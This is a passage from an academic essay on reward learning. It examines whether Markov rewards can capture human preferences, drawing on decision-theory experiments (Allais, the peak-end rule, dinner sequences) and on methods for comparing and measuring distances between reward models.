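The best-known evidence against independence is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students and university staff to imagine choosing between the gambles in the table (*Prospect Theory*, 1979). The amounts are in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 was about what a typical family earned in a month.

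| People asked | What the majority chose | What they turned down | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| 95 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% |
| 72 | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500 and 66% chance of 2,400 | 82% |
| 72 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 83% |

No utility function fits the majority choices in the first two rows. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. The first row requires

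*u*(3,000) > 0.8*u*(4,000).

The second row requires 0.2*u*(4,000) > 0.25*u*(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives

0.8*u*(4,000) > *u*(3,000).

The gambles in the second row are those in the first, each mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, such a mixture can't change the preference. The third and fourth rows conflict in the same way. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in the third row leaves 0.34*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500), but the preference in the fourth row implies the opposite inequality.

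Kahneman and Tversky also presented the second choice to 141 people as a two-stage game. The game had a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Otherwise, the player would get either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and had to choose between them before the game began. The overall chances are the same as in the second row, but 78% chose the 3,000. Their answers agree with the first row, as independence requires. An MDP can treat the two-stage game and the single gamble as different histories, so this result gives some support to defenders of reward, whose agents face risk one step at a time. But a designer may get different answers depending on whether they describe a policy by its overall chances of success or step by step.

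The violations may also be small. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2026) use a standard model of such choices, in which people distort the probabilities, and find that raising the 25% chance of 3,000 to 27% is enough to remove the contradiction. They give the shares for the first two rows as 82% and 83%, which belong to the other pair. They also prove that if a person's break-even chances for mixtures are always within ε of what independence predicts, some expected utility function differs by less than ε(n − 1), on a scale from 0 to 1, from a utility function that matches the person's choices, where n is the number of possible outcomes.

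I find this less reassuring for reward than it sounds. In the same model, the 80% chance of 4,000 would have to rise to about 94% to be as good as a certain 3,000, so the departure looks small only at one end of the scale. Also, with ε at 0.02, the guarantee rules nothing out once there are 51 outcomes, because the permitted gap then covers the whole scale. A policy can lead to thousands of different histories.

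People may violate other axioms more badly than they violate independence. *Ever since Allais* reports an experiment that tested all the axioms of expected utility on the same people. For most of them, violations of independence were statistically significant but minor compared with failures to order options consistently or to prefer more to less.

### Pain judged by its worst and last moments

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested how people judge an unpleasant experience after it ends. Thirty-two male students each completed two trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The experimenters told the students to expect a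 third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, but 22 of the 32 participants chose it. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose it. In a replication where participants didn't have to report discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the long one.

The researchers explain this with the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and its length matters little. In an earlier study, patients rated colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and the length had no significant effect on their ratings.

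A Markov reward can fit the choice of the long trial, but the obvious way to do it has a bad consequence. Extending a history changes its return by the reward for the added part, multiplied by a discount that can't be negative. For the long trial to have the higher return, the warming water must therefore have a positive reward. A machine that maximised this reward would then have a reason to plunge a dry hand into it.

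A better way is to attach the penalty to taking the hand out. On the students' 14-point scale, discomfort was about 8.4 at the end of the short trial and 5.7 at the end of the long one. If the state records the current discomfort, penalties of these sizes fit the choice. So a Markov reward can express a judgment based only on the last moment. If the judgment depends on the worst moment, which may be far in the past, the state has to record that moment too.

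Complete indifference to duration is harder to fit. Suppose someone judges two minutes of steady pain to be exactly as bad as one. If *t* is a minute of this pain, then

*r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*r*(*t*) = *r*(*t*),

so either *r*(*t*) or γ(*t*) is zero. Either the pain costs nothing or nothing that happens after it matters.

### Dinners that get better

People often want good things to come last. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, describe a study in which 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Most preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those who did, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two,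 but when offered both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the French one last.

No reward with a constant discount factor γ of 1 or less fits this preference for having the Greek dinner first. If the French dinner is worth *f* and the Greek one *g*, with *f* > *g*, having the French one first is better by (*f* − *g*)(1 − γ), which is never negative. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) notes that such preferences seem to imply a negative discount rate, that is, a discount factor above 1. Gershman suggests that people value getting more than they expected, which happens as long as things keep improving. An ordinary MDP can also represent this if its state includes the relevant facts about the person.

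The theorem by Bowling and colleagues offers a simpler solution, because it lets every transition have its own discount. Say the French dinner is worth 10 and multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.4, since ordinary food then disappoints. The Greek dinner is worth 6, with a multiplier of 0.9. French first gives 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 12.4, and Greek first gives 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15. If a dinner at home is worth 0 and also has a multiplier of 0.9, a French dinner without a Greek one is still better sooner than later.

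However, Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people who have the French dinner in one month will eat at home a month later anyway, so both questions describe practically the same two histories. Yet the majority wanted the French dinner first under one description and last under the other. No ranking of histories can match both answers, however the reward and the state are defined.

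The preference for improvement also depends on how researchers ask about it. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 100 people waiting for jury duty to spread 30 massages, 30 movies and 30 severe headaches over eight years. About half of the schedules were even, and the rest were as likely to get worse as to get better. How people spread the massages was almost unrelated to how they spread the headaches (correlation 0.03), so a single discount factor per person would explain very little.

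Another of Loewenstein and Prelec's questions is a more serious problem for reward. They asked 51 museum visitors to plan five Saturday dinners:

| Plan | Saturday 1 | Saturday 2 | Saturday 3 | Saturday 4 | Saturday 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | Home | Home |
| B | Home | Home | French | Home | Home |
| C | French | Home | Home | Home | Lobster |
| D | Home | Home | French | Home | Lobster |

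Most respondents (88%) chose B over A, but 51% chose C over D, although the second pair of plans differs from the first only in that both plans end with a lobster dinner. At least 20 of the 51 respondents must have chosen both B and C.

Even a separate discount for each kind of dinner can't produce this switch. In both plans, the first four Saturdays include one French dinner and three at home, so their discounts multiply to the same number. Replacing the last dinner at home with lobster therefore adds the same amount to both plans. A reward could fit the answers if the state recorded the date or the time since the last treat. Loewenstein and Prelec think people like to spread their treats evenly, which seems a sensible goal.

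### Putting the same event first

The lobster comes at the end of both plans, but a shared event at the beginning tests the fifth axiom more sharply. Suppose someone judges a painful episode exactly by the peak-end rule, preferring a lower average of the worst pain and the final pain.

| Pains in order | Worst | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6, 3, 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
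| 6, 5, 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

This person prefers (3, 2) to (5, 1). Adding a pain of 6 to the start of both episodes reverses the preference, because the worst moment is then the same in both and only the last moment makes a difference.

A Markov reward can't reproduce this reversal. Under the fifth axiom, putting an event *t* first multiplies the difference in utility between two continuations by γ(*t*). Because γ(*t*) is never negative, this can shrink the difference to zero but can't change its sign, even if discounts may exceed 1. Putting several events first can't change the sign either. This holds whether or not the person obeys independence, since none of the four episodes involves chance.

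As with the plant, a richer state removes the problem. If the state includes the worst pain so far and the latest pain, the reward for each step can be the negative of the change in their average, and this reward fits all four rows.

The cold-water experiment is half of this test. The shared event is a minute in 14°C water, followed by either 30 seconds of slowly warming water or nothing. Most students chose the warming water. Kahneman and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone would choose those 30 seconds over nothing without the minute before them, but surely almost nobody would. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments with a similar structure, in which adding a tiny reward to the end of a sequence can make the whole sequence less attractive, even though the tiny reward alone is presumably better than nothing.

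### Telling a reversal from noise

A designer can turn this into a procedure for checking a proposed state before fitting any reward to it:

1. Choose two continuations, A and B, and an event *t* that could come before either. Check that the proposed state treats A and B in the same way whether or not *t* has happened.
2. Ask the person to choose between A and B.
3. Ask for a choice between *t* followed by A and *t* followed by B, and make clear that *t* will happen either way.
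4. Repeat both questions several times, in mixed order and with other questions in between.
5. If the reversal persists, show it to the person, ask for the reason, and offer a chance to change either answer.

Repeating each question matters because people answer inconsistently even when nothing has changed. Someone with a fixed preference who gives the wrong answer 20% of the time will seem to reverse it 32% of the time when asked each question once. The designer can instead ask each question three times and count a reversal only if all three answers without *t* are the same and all three with *t* are the opposite. This lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.8%.

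But *t* may make A and B almost equally good, which is what a small γ(*t*) means. A person who is sure of the first answer and guesses the second will meet the three-answer standard for a reversal one time in eight. Requiring five answers reduces this to one in 32. Strict standards also miss real reversals. With a 20% error rate, someone who truly reverses would meet the three-answer standard only 26% of the time, so testing many pairs is better than relying on one.

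Random errors might also explain Allais's pattern, a possibility that *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010) examines. A rough calculation suggests that errors could account for most of one of Kahneman and Tversky's results but not the other. Suppose the 80% of people who took the certain 3,000 found the next choice so close that they guessed, while everyone else chose the gamble for 4,000 both times. Then 60% would choose the 20% chance of 4,000, not much below the actual 65% in a sample of 95. For the other pair of choices, guessing would explain at most 59%, far below the actual 83%.

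### Errors and goals

Defenders of reward can reply that these experiments reveal errors people make in pursuing their goals, and that the goals themselves may satisfy the axioms. Kahneman and colleagues interpret their result this way. They believe that students who chose the long trial would still have taken a dry towel if offered one after 60 seconds. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use this knowledge, and one muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense."

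It isn't obvious which preference a designer should follow. Kahneman and colleagues consider a doctor who could add some milder pain to the end of a procedure so that patients remember it less badly. Patients who only hear about the longer version would probably refuse it, while those who have been through both would mostly choose it again. We usually trust people more when they speak from experience, but here experience leads them to choose more pain.

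One can test whether an inconsistent choice was an error by showing people the inconsistency and seeing whether they want to correct it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to say which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then gave them choices between lotteries that could conflict with those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit, which supports the defenders of reward.

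Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and got nearly the opposite result. They point out that Nielsen and Rehbeck listed the standard axioms next to nonsensical ones, which may have made the standard ones look better, and told people that their choices were inconsistent with a rule. Herweg and colleagues dropped the nonsensical axioms, used neutral language and let everyone revise any of their choices. Their main analysis covers 237 people and four axioms.

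Support for the axioms varied widely. About 83% of participants wanted to follow the rule against choosing a lottery that is worse at every level of winnings, and 68% wanted to follow transitivity. Only 40% wanted to follow *branch independence*, which says that an outcome two lotteries share with equal probability shouldn't affect the choice between them. Participants who endorsed an axiom then violated it about as often as those who didn't endorse it (41% versus 39% of the time).

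In a quarter of all cases, people violated an axiom and their later decisions clearly suggested whether the violation was a mistake or intentional. In 30% of these cases, the person corrected the choice and ended up endorsing the axiom, so the researchers count the original violation as a mistake. In the other 70%, the person kept violating the axiom and didn't endorse it, so the researchers count the violation as intentional.

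I suspect that 70% is too high. To endorse an axiom, people had to let it determine their choices, and some may have declined because they like to make their own decisions. A person who declined, violated the axiom and then changed nothing counts as rejecting it on purpose, but may just have been bored. Even a much lower figure, though, would mean that many violations remain after people reconsider them.

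Some of these people may have had a reason for their choices that a fuller description of the outcomes would capture. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries in which breaking an axiom could help someone avoid regret. In one, the better lottery pays nothing in a case where the worse one would have paid €30. A defender of reward can enlarge the state so that the history records what the other option would have paid. Avoiding regret can then be part of the goal, and the choice no longer has to break the axiom.

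These revision experiments used one-off gambles for money, so they don't show how people would respond to a reversal over time. None of the experiments described here put the same event before two continuations, compared people's answers with and without it, and then asked them to explain the difference. The explanation would matter more to a designer than the reversal. Someone who chose plans B and C might say that a French dinner and a lobster dinner only two weeks apart would be too much, and the designer should then add the date of the last treat to the state. But someone who chose the long cold-water trial might switch to the short one after seeing the two times side by side, and the designer should then discard the first answer instead of adding to the state.

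## Comparing candidate models of a person's goal

When someone's answers don't fit a proposed reward, a designer can add facts to the state, switch to another kind of model or treat the answers as mistaken. To help choose, the designer can fit each candidate to the same judgements and check how well it predicts judgements left out of the fitting.

### Scoring models on unseen judgements

Each candidate model gives every history a score, and a formula for human choice turns the scores into probabilities. In the most common formula, the logistic, a person chooses history A over history B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. *Cross-entropy loss* measures how well the model predicts the person's choices. It is the average of −ln of the probability the model assigned to each choice the person made, in units called nats. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns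 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The test has to use answers held out from training. A reward with memory includes the ordinary Markov reward as a special case, so it will always fit the training answers at least as well, even if the added memory only fits noise.

Suppose the plant's owner compares pairs of days, each with two visits by the robot, and chooses one watering over none, and one over two, with 90% probability in each case. The table compares three models without discounting. The first is a Markov reward that depends only on location. The second adds the "watered today" bit and gives a reward for the first watering and an equal penalty for each later one. The third is a short program that awards points only if the day has exactly one watering.

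| Model | One watering over none | One watering over two | Three waterings over none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on location only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reward with the extra bit | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Program | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The first model does no better than guessing, with a loss of 0.69 against 0.33 for the other two, because a reward based only on location can't favor one watering over both none and two. Answers about two-visit days can't distinguish the reward with memory from the program, however many the owner gives. Adding a third daily visit makes it possible to distinguish them, because the reward penalises every extra watering while the program treats all failures alike. Testing predictions in a new environment is therefore a stronger test than asking more questions about the old one, provided the designer fixes the models before seeing the new answers.

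A reward that predicts judgements of ordinary behavior well may still be wrong about the unusual behavior that an agent maximising it will produce, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. The unseen cases in the test set should therefore also include histories from agents trained on each candidate reward.

### People who were taught the goal

Knowing a person's goal makes it easier to study how they turn it into judgements. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people a reward function and then asked them to compare short segments of behavior. Participants recruited online controlled a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 on a white road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, and a roadblock cost $1. After practising, each person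 compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments on one 10-by-10 map. The researchers removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They compared two models of choice. The *partial-return* model, which most research on learning rewards from preferences assumes, scores a segment by the sum of its rewards. The *regret* model scores it by how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. If *V*\*(*s*) is the best return available from state *s*, and chance plays no part in the task, then

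regret = *V*\*(start) − [sum of rewards + *V*\*(end)].

For example, suppose the van starts four steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Moving towards the destination has no regret, but moving away leaves the van six steps from it, which gives a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that about 98% of people will prefer the segment that moves towards the destination.

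The researchers gave both models the true reward, fitted only its scale, and tested the predictions by tenfold cross-validation. They also used each model to learn a reward from the answers, computed the best policy for that reward, and scored the policy under the true reward. A score of 0 is as good as acting at random, and 1 is optimal.

| Model | Loss on unseen answers | Policy learned from the first 1,437 answers |
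|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | |
| Partial return | 0.62 | −12.7 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.999 |

Regret predicts better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The losses correspond to typical probabilities, for the answers people gave, of about 57% under regret and 54% under the other model. The losses are high partly because an answer of "same" is scored as half a preference for each segment, so any model's loss on that answer is at least 0.69.

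The gap between the policies looks much larger because the partial-return model compares segments by their total reward. Adding the same constant to every reward changes the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so under this model, such comparisons can't show whether each step's reward is -1 or +1. In a task that ends at the destination, that difference determines whether the van should hurry there or stay away forever. Knox and colleagues collected the remaining answers specifically to help the partial-return model. Some of those segments ended early, and the researchers fixed the reward after the end at 0, which determines the constant. With all 1,812 answers, both models produced nearly optimal policies, but in batches of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often.

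The advantage did not clearly carry over to new environments. When Knox and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 100 random maps with the same true reward, they found no significant difference between the models at any of the seven training set sizes.

Both models assume a Markov reward, so the study compares accounts of how people judge behavior while holding the goal fixed. It can't show whether a Markov reward fits goals people already have.

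### Choices that depend on past earnings

Even people who know the rewards may not want to maximise the expected total. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in an MDP with four levels and five decisions. A safe action paid €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. A second action paid double but had a one in five chance of dropping the player a level, unless they were at the bottom. A third paid nothing and had a one in three chance of moving the player up a level, unless they were at the top. Participants knew these rules and stated their choices for 33 combinations of level, stage and money earned so far.

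For 10 of the 15 people, the choice depended on the money already earned. A Markov reward that depends only on the level and stage can explain this pattern only as indifference or error. Lazzati and Metelli explain it with a utility function applied to total earnings, which amounts to adding the running total to the state. However, the count includes anyone whose answers varied with past earnings, so a careless answer could put a person among the ten.

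To see which utility function fit best, the researchers calculated the percentage of the maximum expected utility that each participant's policy lost under each function. The average loss was 28% for a linear function, 13% for a square root and 45% for a square.

These figures exaggerate the case for the square root. A policy that earns €100 when €400 is available loses 75% under a linear utility and 50% under a square root, although both utilities rank the two amounts the same way. If each participant's shortfall were of this kind, taking square roots would lower the average loss from 28% to about 16% without providing any evidence about attitudes to risk. It would be fairer to compare how often each utility predicts the action a participant chose.

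Another part of the study comes closer to a test on unseen cases. The researchers built a personal utility for each participant from their answers to eight questions about one-off gambles. Applied to the MDP, these utilities gave an average loss of 22%. For one participant the loss was 2%, compared with 25% for the square root, but for another it was 76%. A utility measured on single gambles may therefore be a poor guide to a sequence of decisions.

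Several utilities can also explain the same choices. For three participants, the linear, square-root and square utilities all gave a loss of about 1%. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can make a person's policy optimal in one environment but have entirely different optimal policies after the rewards or transition probabilities change. Observing the same person in several environments narrows the set of possible utilities, and knowing the optimal policies in every possible environment would determine the utility uniquely.

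### Learning what to remember

In that study, the researchers decided that the relevant memory was a running total. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let a program find the memory itself. It sees whole histories, each labelled with a single number for its return, and must learn three things: a starting memory *h*, a rule δ that updates the memory after each step, and a reward *R* that may depend on it. The predicted return is the sum of

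*R*(*s*, *a*, *h*′), where *h*′ = δ(*h*, *s*, *a*).

An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, supplies the memory. For comparison, the researchers trained a network that scores each step separately, as a Markov reward does.

In five test tasks, the reward depended on facts missing from the state. In one, standing in a treasure zone gave a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that, but the state held only the agent's position. Twenty steps in the zone could therefore be worth −20 or +20, but a reward function based only on position has to give both the same value. In another task, the treasure was worth nothing until the agent had collected a key. In a harder version, the treasure's value depended on how long the agent had spent in a charging zone.

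The models with memory reconstructed the hidden rewards accurately. Each also passed its memory to the agent during training, and these agents matched or outperformed agents that had the true rewards and hidden facts.

A program computed the returns for all of these histories, so none of the labels came from people. The researchers also knew that two numbers would be enough memory for every task, and they gave the networks two. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover a simple memory when one exists, but not how often human judgements need one.

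If a model with memory predicted real human judgements better than one without, the reason would still be unclear. As Early and colleagues note, the memory could hold a fact about the world, such as whether the agent has the key, or a fact about the judge, such as a tendency to remember the worst moment. An agent should take the first kind of fact into account, but if it maximises a reward that includes the second, it may learn to exploit the judge's bias.

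### Can any scalar reward fit?

A designer can test all candidate rewards at once before choosing among them. The most flexible scalar model gives each history its own freely fitted score, which need not come from a Markov reward or any particular memory. If even this model predicts worse than a table with a separate probability for every pair of histories, the problem is using a single score for each history.

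Three people are enough to produce such a case. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a person picked at random from the three gives each answer, each of these preferences appears with probability 2/3.

Under the logistic formula, a probability of 2/3 requires a difference in reward of ln 2, about 0.69. But differences around a cycle must cancel:

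[*r*(A) − *r*(B)] + [*r*(B) − *r*(C)] + [*r*(C) − *r*(A)] = 0.

To match the data exactly, the three reward differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but they always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three options the same reward. The average loss for a comparison with reward difference *d* is ln(1 + e^(−*d*)) + *d*/3. The *d*/3 terms cancel around the cycle, and the remaining function curves upwards, so its total is smallest when the three differences are equal, which means each is zero.

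The best scalar model therefore predicts 1/2 every time and has a loss of 0.693 nats per comparison. The table of pairs predicts 2/3 and has a loss of 0.636, which is about 0.057 lower. With 70 independent comparisons, a standard likelihood-ratio test would detect this small difference about 80% of the time.

Adding memory can't help, because A, B and C may already be complete histories, each of which the model can give any score. But each of the three people has a consistent ranking that a reward could express. The failure comes from pooling their answers. A model with a separate reward for each person predicts the 2/3 exactly.

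A weaker version of the test is easier to misread. Suppose a person firmly ranks A above B above C but, whatever the pair, picks the option they prefer only 60% of the time. The logistic formula converts each 60% into a reward difference of about 0.41. Adding the differences between A and B and between B and C gives 0.81, but comparing A and C directly gives 0.41. No scalar reward fits these numbers under the logistic formula, although the person's ranking is consistent. The formula wrongly assumes that people make fewer mistakes when options are further apart. A true cycle, in which each option beats the next more than half the time, rules out a scalar reward under any formula that makes the higher-reward option the more likely choice.

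### Richer representations expose cycles

Companies that train language models often fit one reward to many people's comparisons of responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens when that reward is computed only from each response's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the response. Two responses with the same embedding must then get the same reward.

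The loss beyond the best possible provably splits exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same. The *agreement cost* arises when no scalar reward can match the preferences that remain visible.

In the three-way cycle, if the embedding separates A, B and C, there is no embedding loss, and the full 0.057 nats are agreement cost. If it merges A and C, then B loses to one member of the merged pair and beats the other, each with a probability of 2/3. B's average probability of winning is therefore 1/2, so the cycle disappears and the 0.057 nats become embedding loss. The model predicts equally badly in both cases, but a designer who looked only at the merged preferences would see no conflict.

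Dong and colleagues tested the split on simulated preferences and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

If a detailed embedding keeps every distinction that a coarse one makes, a reward on the detailed embedding can copy any reward on the coarse one, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. An increase must come from imperfect fitting or from embeddings that drop some of the earlier distinctions. The theorem therefore gives a reason to look for disagreement when a more detailed model stops improving, but no reason to hide differences between responses when the fitting is exact.

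### Different rewards, same data

A reward that predicts well may still be one of many that would predict equally well. The best-known reason is *potential-based shaping*, the kind of added reward that Ng and colleagues proved safe. For any function Φ of the state, called a potential, it changes the reward to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Along a history, the agent gains each state's discounted potential on entering and loses it on leaving. These terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the start state, provided later potentials fade through discounting or the final state has a potential of zero. If the plant has a potential of 10 and the hall 0, with γ = 0.9, the robot earns an extra 9 whenever it arrives at the plant and loses 10 whenever it leaves. This changes every policy's value by the same amount, although someone reading the rewards might conclude that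 the owner wants the robot to stay near the plant.

Two other changes don't change how policies are ranked. One multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The other, called *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between possible next states without changing the average reward for each state and action, as with the two equivalent rewards for the robot whose valve sticks. In a fixed environment where every state is reachable, two Markov rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

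How much of this ambiguity remains depends on which comparisons people are asked to make. Comparisons of complete histories from the same start can't reveal shaping. Under the partial-return model, comparisons of short segments can, because the potentials at the ends of a segment don't cancel. Under the regret model, they can't, because *V*\* changes by exactly enough to compensate. For a deterministic task without discounting, regret is minus the sum of rewards shaped with *V*\* as the potential. A partial-return model with a separate reward for every transition could therefore make exactly the same predictions as the regret model. A difference in fit between the two models then shows that people looked ahead, not that they had a different goal.

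These ambiguities are harmless while the environment stays the same, because they don't change how policies rank, but others can change which policy is best. Under the partial-return model, answers without random errors may show only which outcomes are better, not by how much. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. People who judge the outcomes will always rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10.

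### Errors in the assumed model of choice

Learning a reward from behavior also requires an assumption about how often people make mistakes. In a common model, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β*r*), where *r* is its reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and makes almost no mistakes when β is very large. Many researchers simply set β to 1.

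Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating a person's rationality level, β, harms reward learning more than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. If the learning program assumes β = 1, this mistake has a probability of 27% under the true reward. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so the program treats the mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β.

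To address this, they calibrate first. In their experiments, people or simulated people pursued four known rewards and gave feedback five times for each. The program estimated β from this feedback and then learned an unknown reward. This worked better than the default, even for people whose mistakes followed a systematic bias instead of the assumed formula. Calibration also sets the scale of the rewards. Comparisons alone can't do this because they depend only on the product of β and the size of the rewards, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing.

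A fair comparison should fit an error rate for every candidate model in the same way, and perhaps test each with more than one formula for how people choose. Otherwise, a reward with memory might fit better only because its extra flexibility compensates for a wrong assumption about mistakes. Even error rates calibrated on assigned goals may not apply when the goal is a person's own or when the designer changes the interface.

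### Measuring the distance between rewards

If many reward functions fit, a designer will want to know whether the differences between them matter. The size of the numerical difference between two rewards doesn't show this. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but leaves every preference the same. A reward whose values are all close to zero is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

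A better distance first removes the differences that don't matter. Skalse and colleagues define a family of these distances, called STARC metrics. Each metric replaces every reward with a standard version, which is the same for all rewards related by shaping or S′-redistribution. It then divides each standard version by its size and measures how far apart the results are.

The calculation is easy for a robot with one state, three actions and an endless discounted task. One valid way to standardise a reward is to subtract its average over the three actions. We then divide each of the two standardised rewards by its length and take half the Euclidean distance between the results, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

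| Rewards for the three actions | After subtracting the average | Distance from the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| 20, 15, 10 | 5, 0, −5 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The second reward has much larger numbers than the first but represents the same preferences. The third has the same best action as the first, but the distance between them is 0.5 because the third reverses the order of the other two actions. This difference matters if training stops early. An agent that switches from the second action to the third improves under the third reward, but under the first its reward falls by half the gap between the best and worst actions.

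A STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves. A small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. If the values of every policy under two standardised rewards differ by at most *k*, then a change of policy that raises value under one reward can lower it by at most 2*k* under the other. There is also a bound in the other direction. Without it, two rewards could be far apart even though confusing them did little harm, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains.

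An earlier distance, EPIC, removes shaping and scale but not S′-redistribution. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions and converts it to √((1 − ρ)/2). In the one-state example, it gives the same distances as the table. EPIC doesn't need the transition probabilities, so it can be used when they are unknown. Its inventors also proved a bound on the loss from following the best policy for the wrong reward.

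However, EPIC pairs states and next states independently, so it counts transitions that can't happen. Two reward functions that assign the same very large rewards to impossible transitions will look almost identical, even if they differ on everything the robot can do. Skalse and colleagues measure the worst-case loss over every change of policy, relative to the range of possible values, and prove that EPIC guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked this loss more closely than EPIC did. However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment, so it may change if the robot's valve is repaired.

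All these distances compare one reward with another, so they can't show when neither fits the person. If two teams each fit a scalar reward to the three-way cycle, both will give A, B and C equal rewards. The distance between their results is zero, even though both lose 0.057 nats on every comparison. Two teams that leave out the "watered today" bit will also agree with each other. Measuring the distance to the "true reward" wouldn't help either, because no such reward exists on those states.

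The designer therefore has to start by comparing each reward's loss on unseen judgements with that of a table of pairs or another unrestricted model. Distances are useful afterwards, for comparing the rewards that pass. If those rewards are all close together in the environment where the robot will work, the choice between them hardly matters. If two are far apart, the designer can look for two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders and ask the owner to compare the results.

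## Elicitation interfaces and the gap between stated and underlying goals

Every test of a candidate reward relies on a reward, an instruction or a series of choices that the owner has given the designer. People choose what to say by imagining what the agent will do. An owner who gives a robot +1 for each watering may have assumed that it visits the plant once a day. If it visits twice and soaks the plant, the owner misjudged the robot's route but still doesn't want wet soil. A stated reward is evidence about the underlying goal, and the designer has to know what the person believed about the agent and its environment to interpret it.

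### Rewards by trial and error

Even experts misjudge what behavior a reward will produce. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a simple game. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

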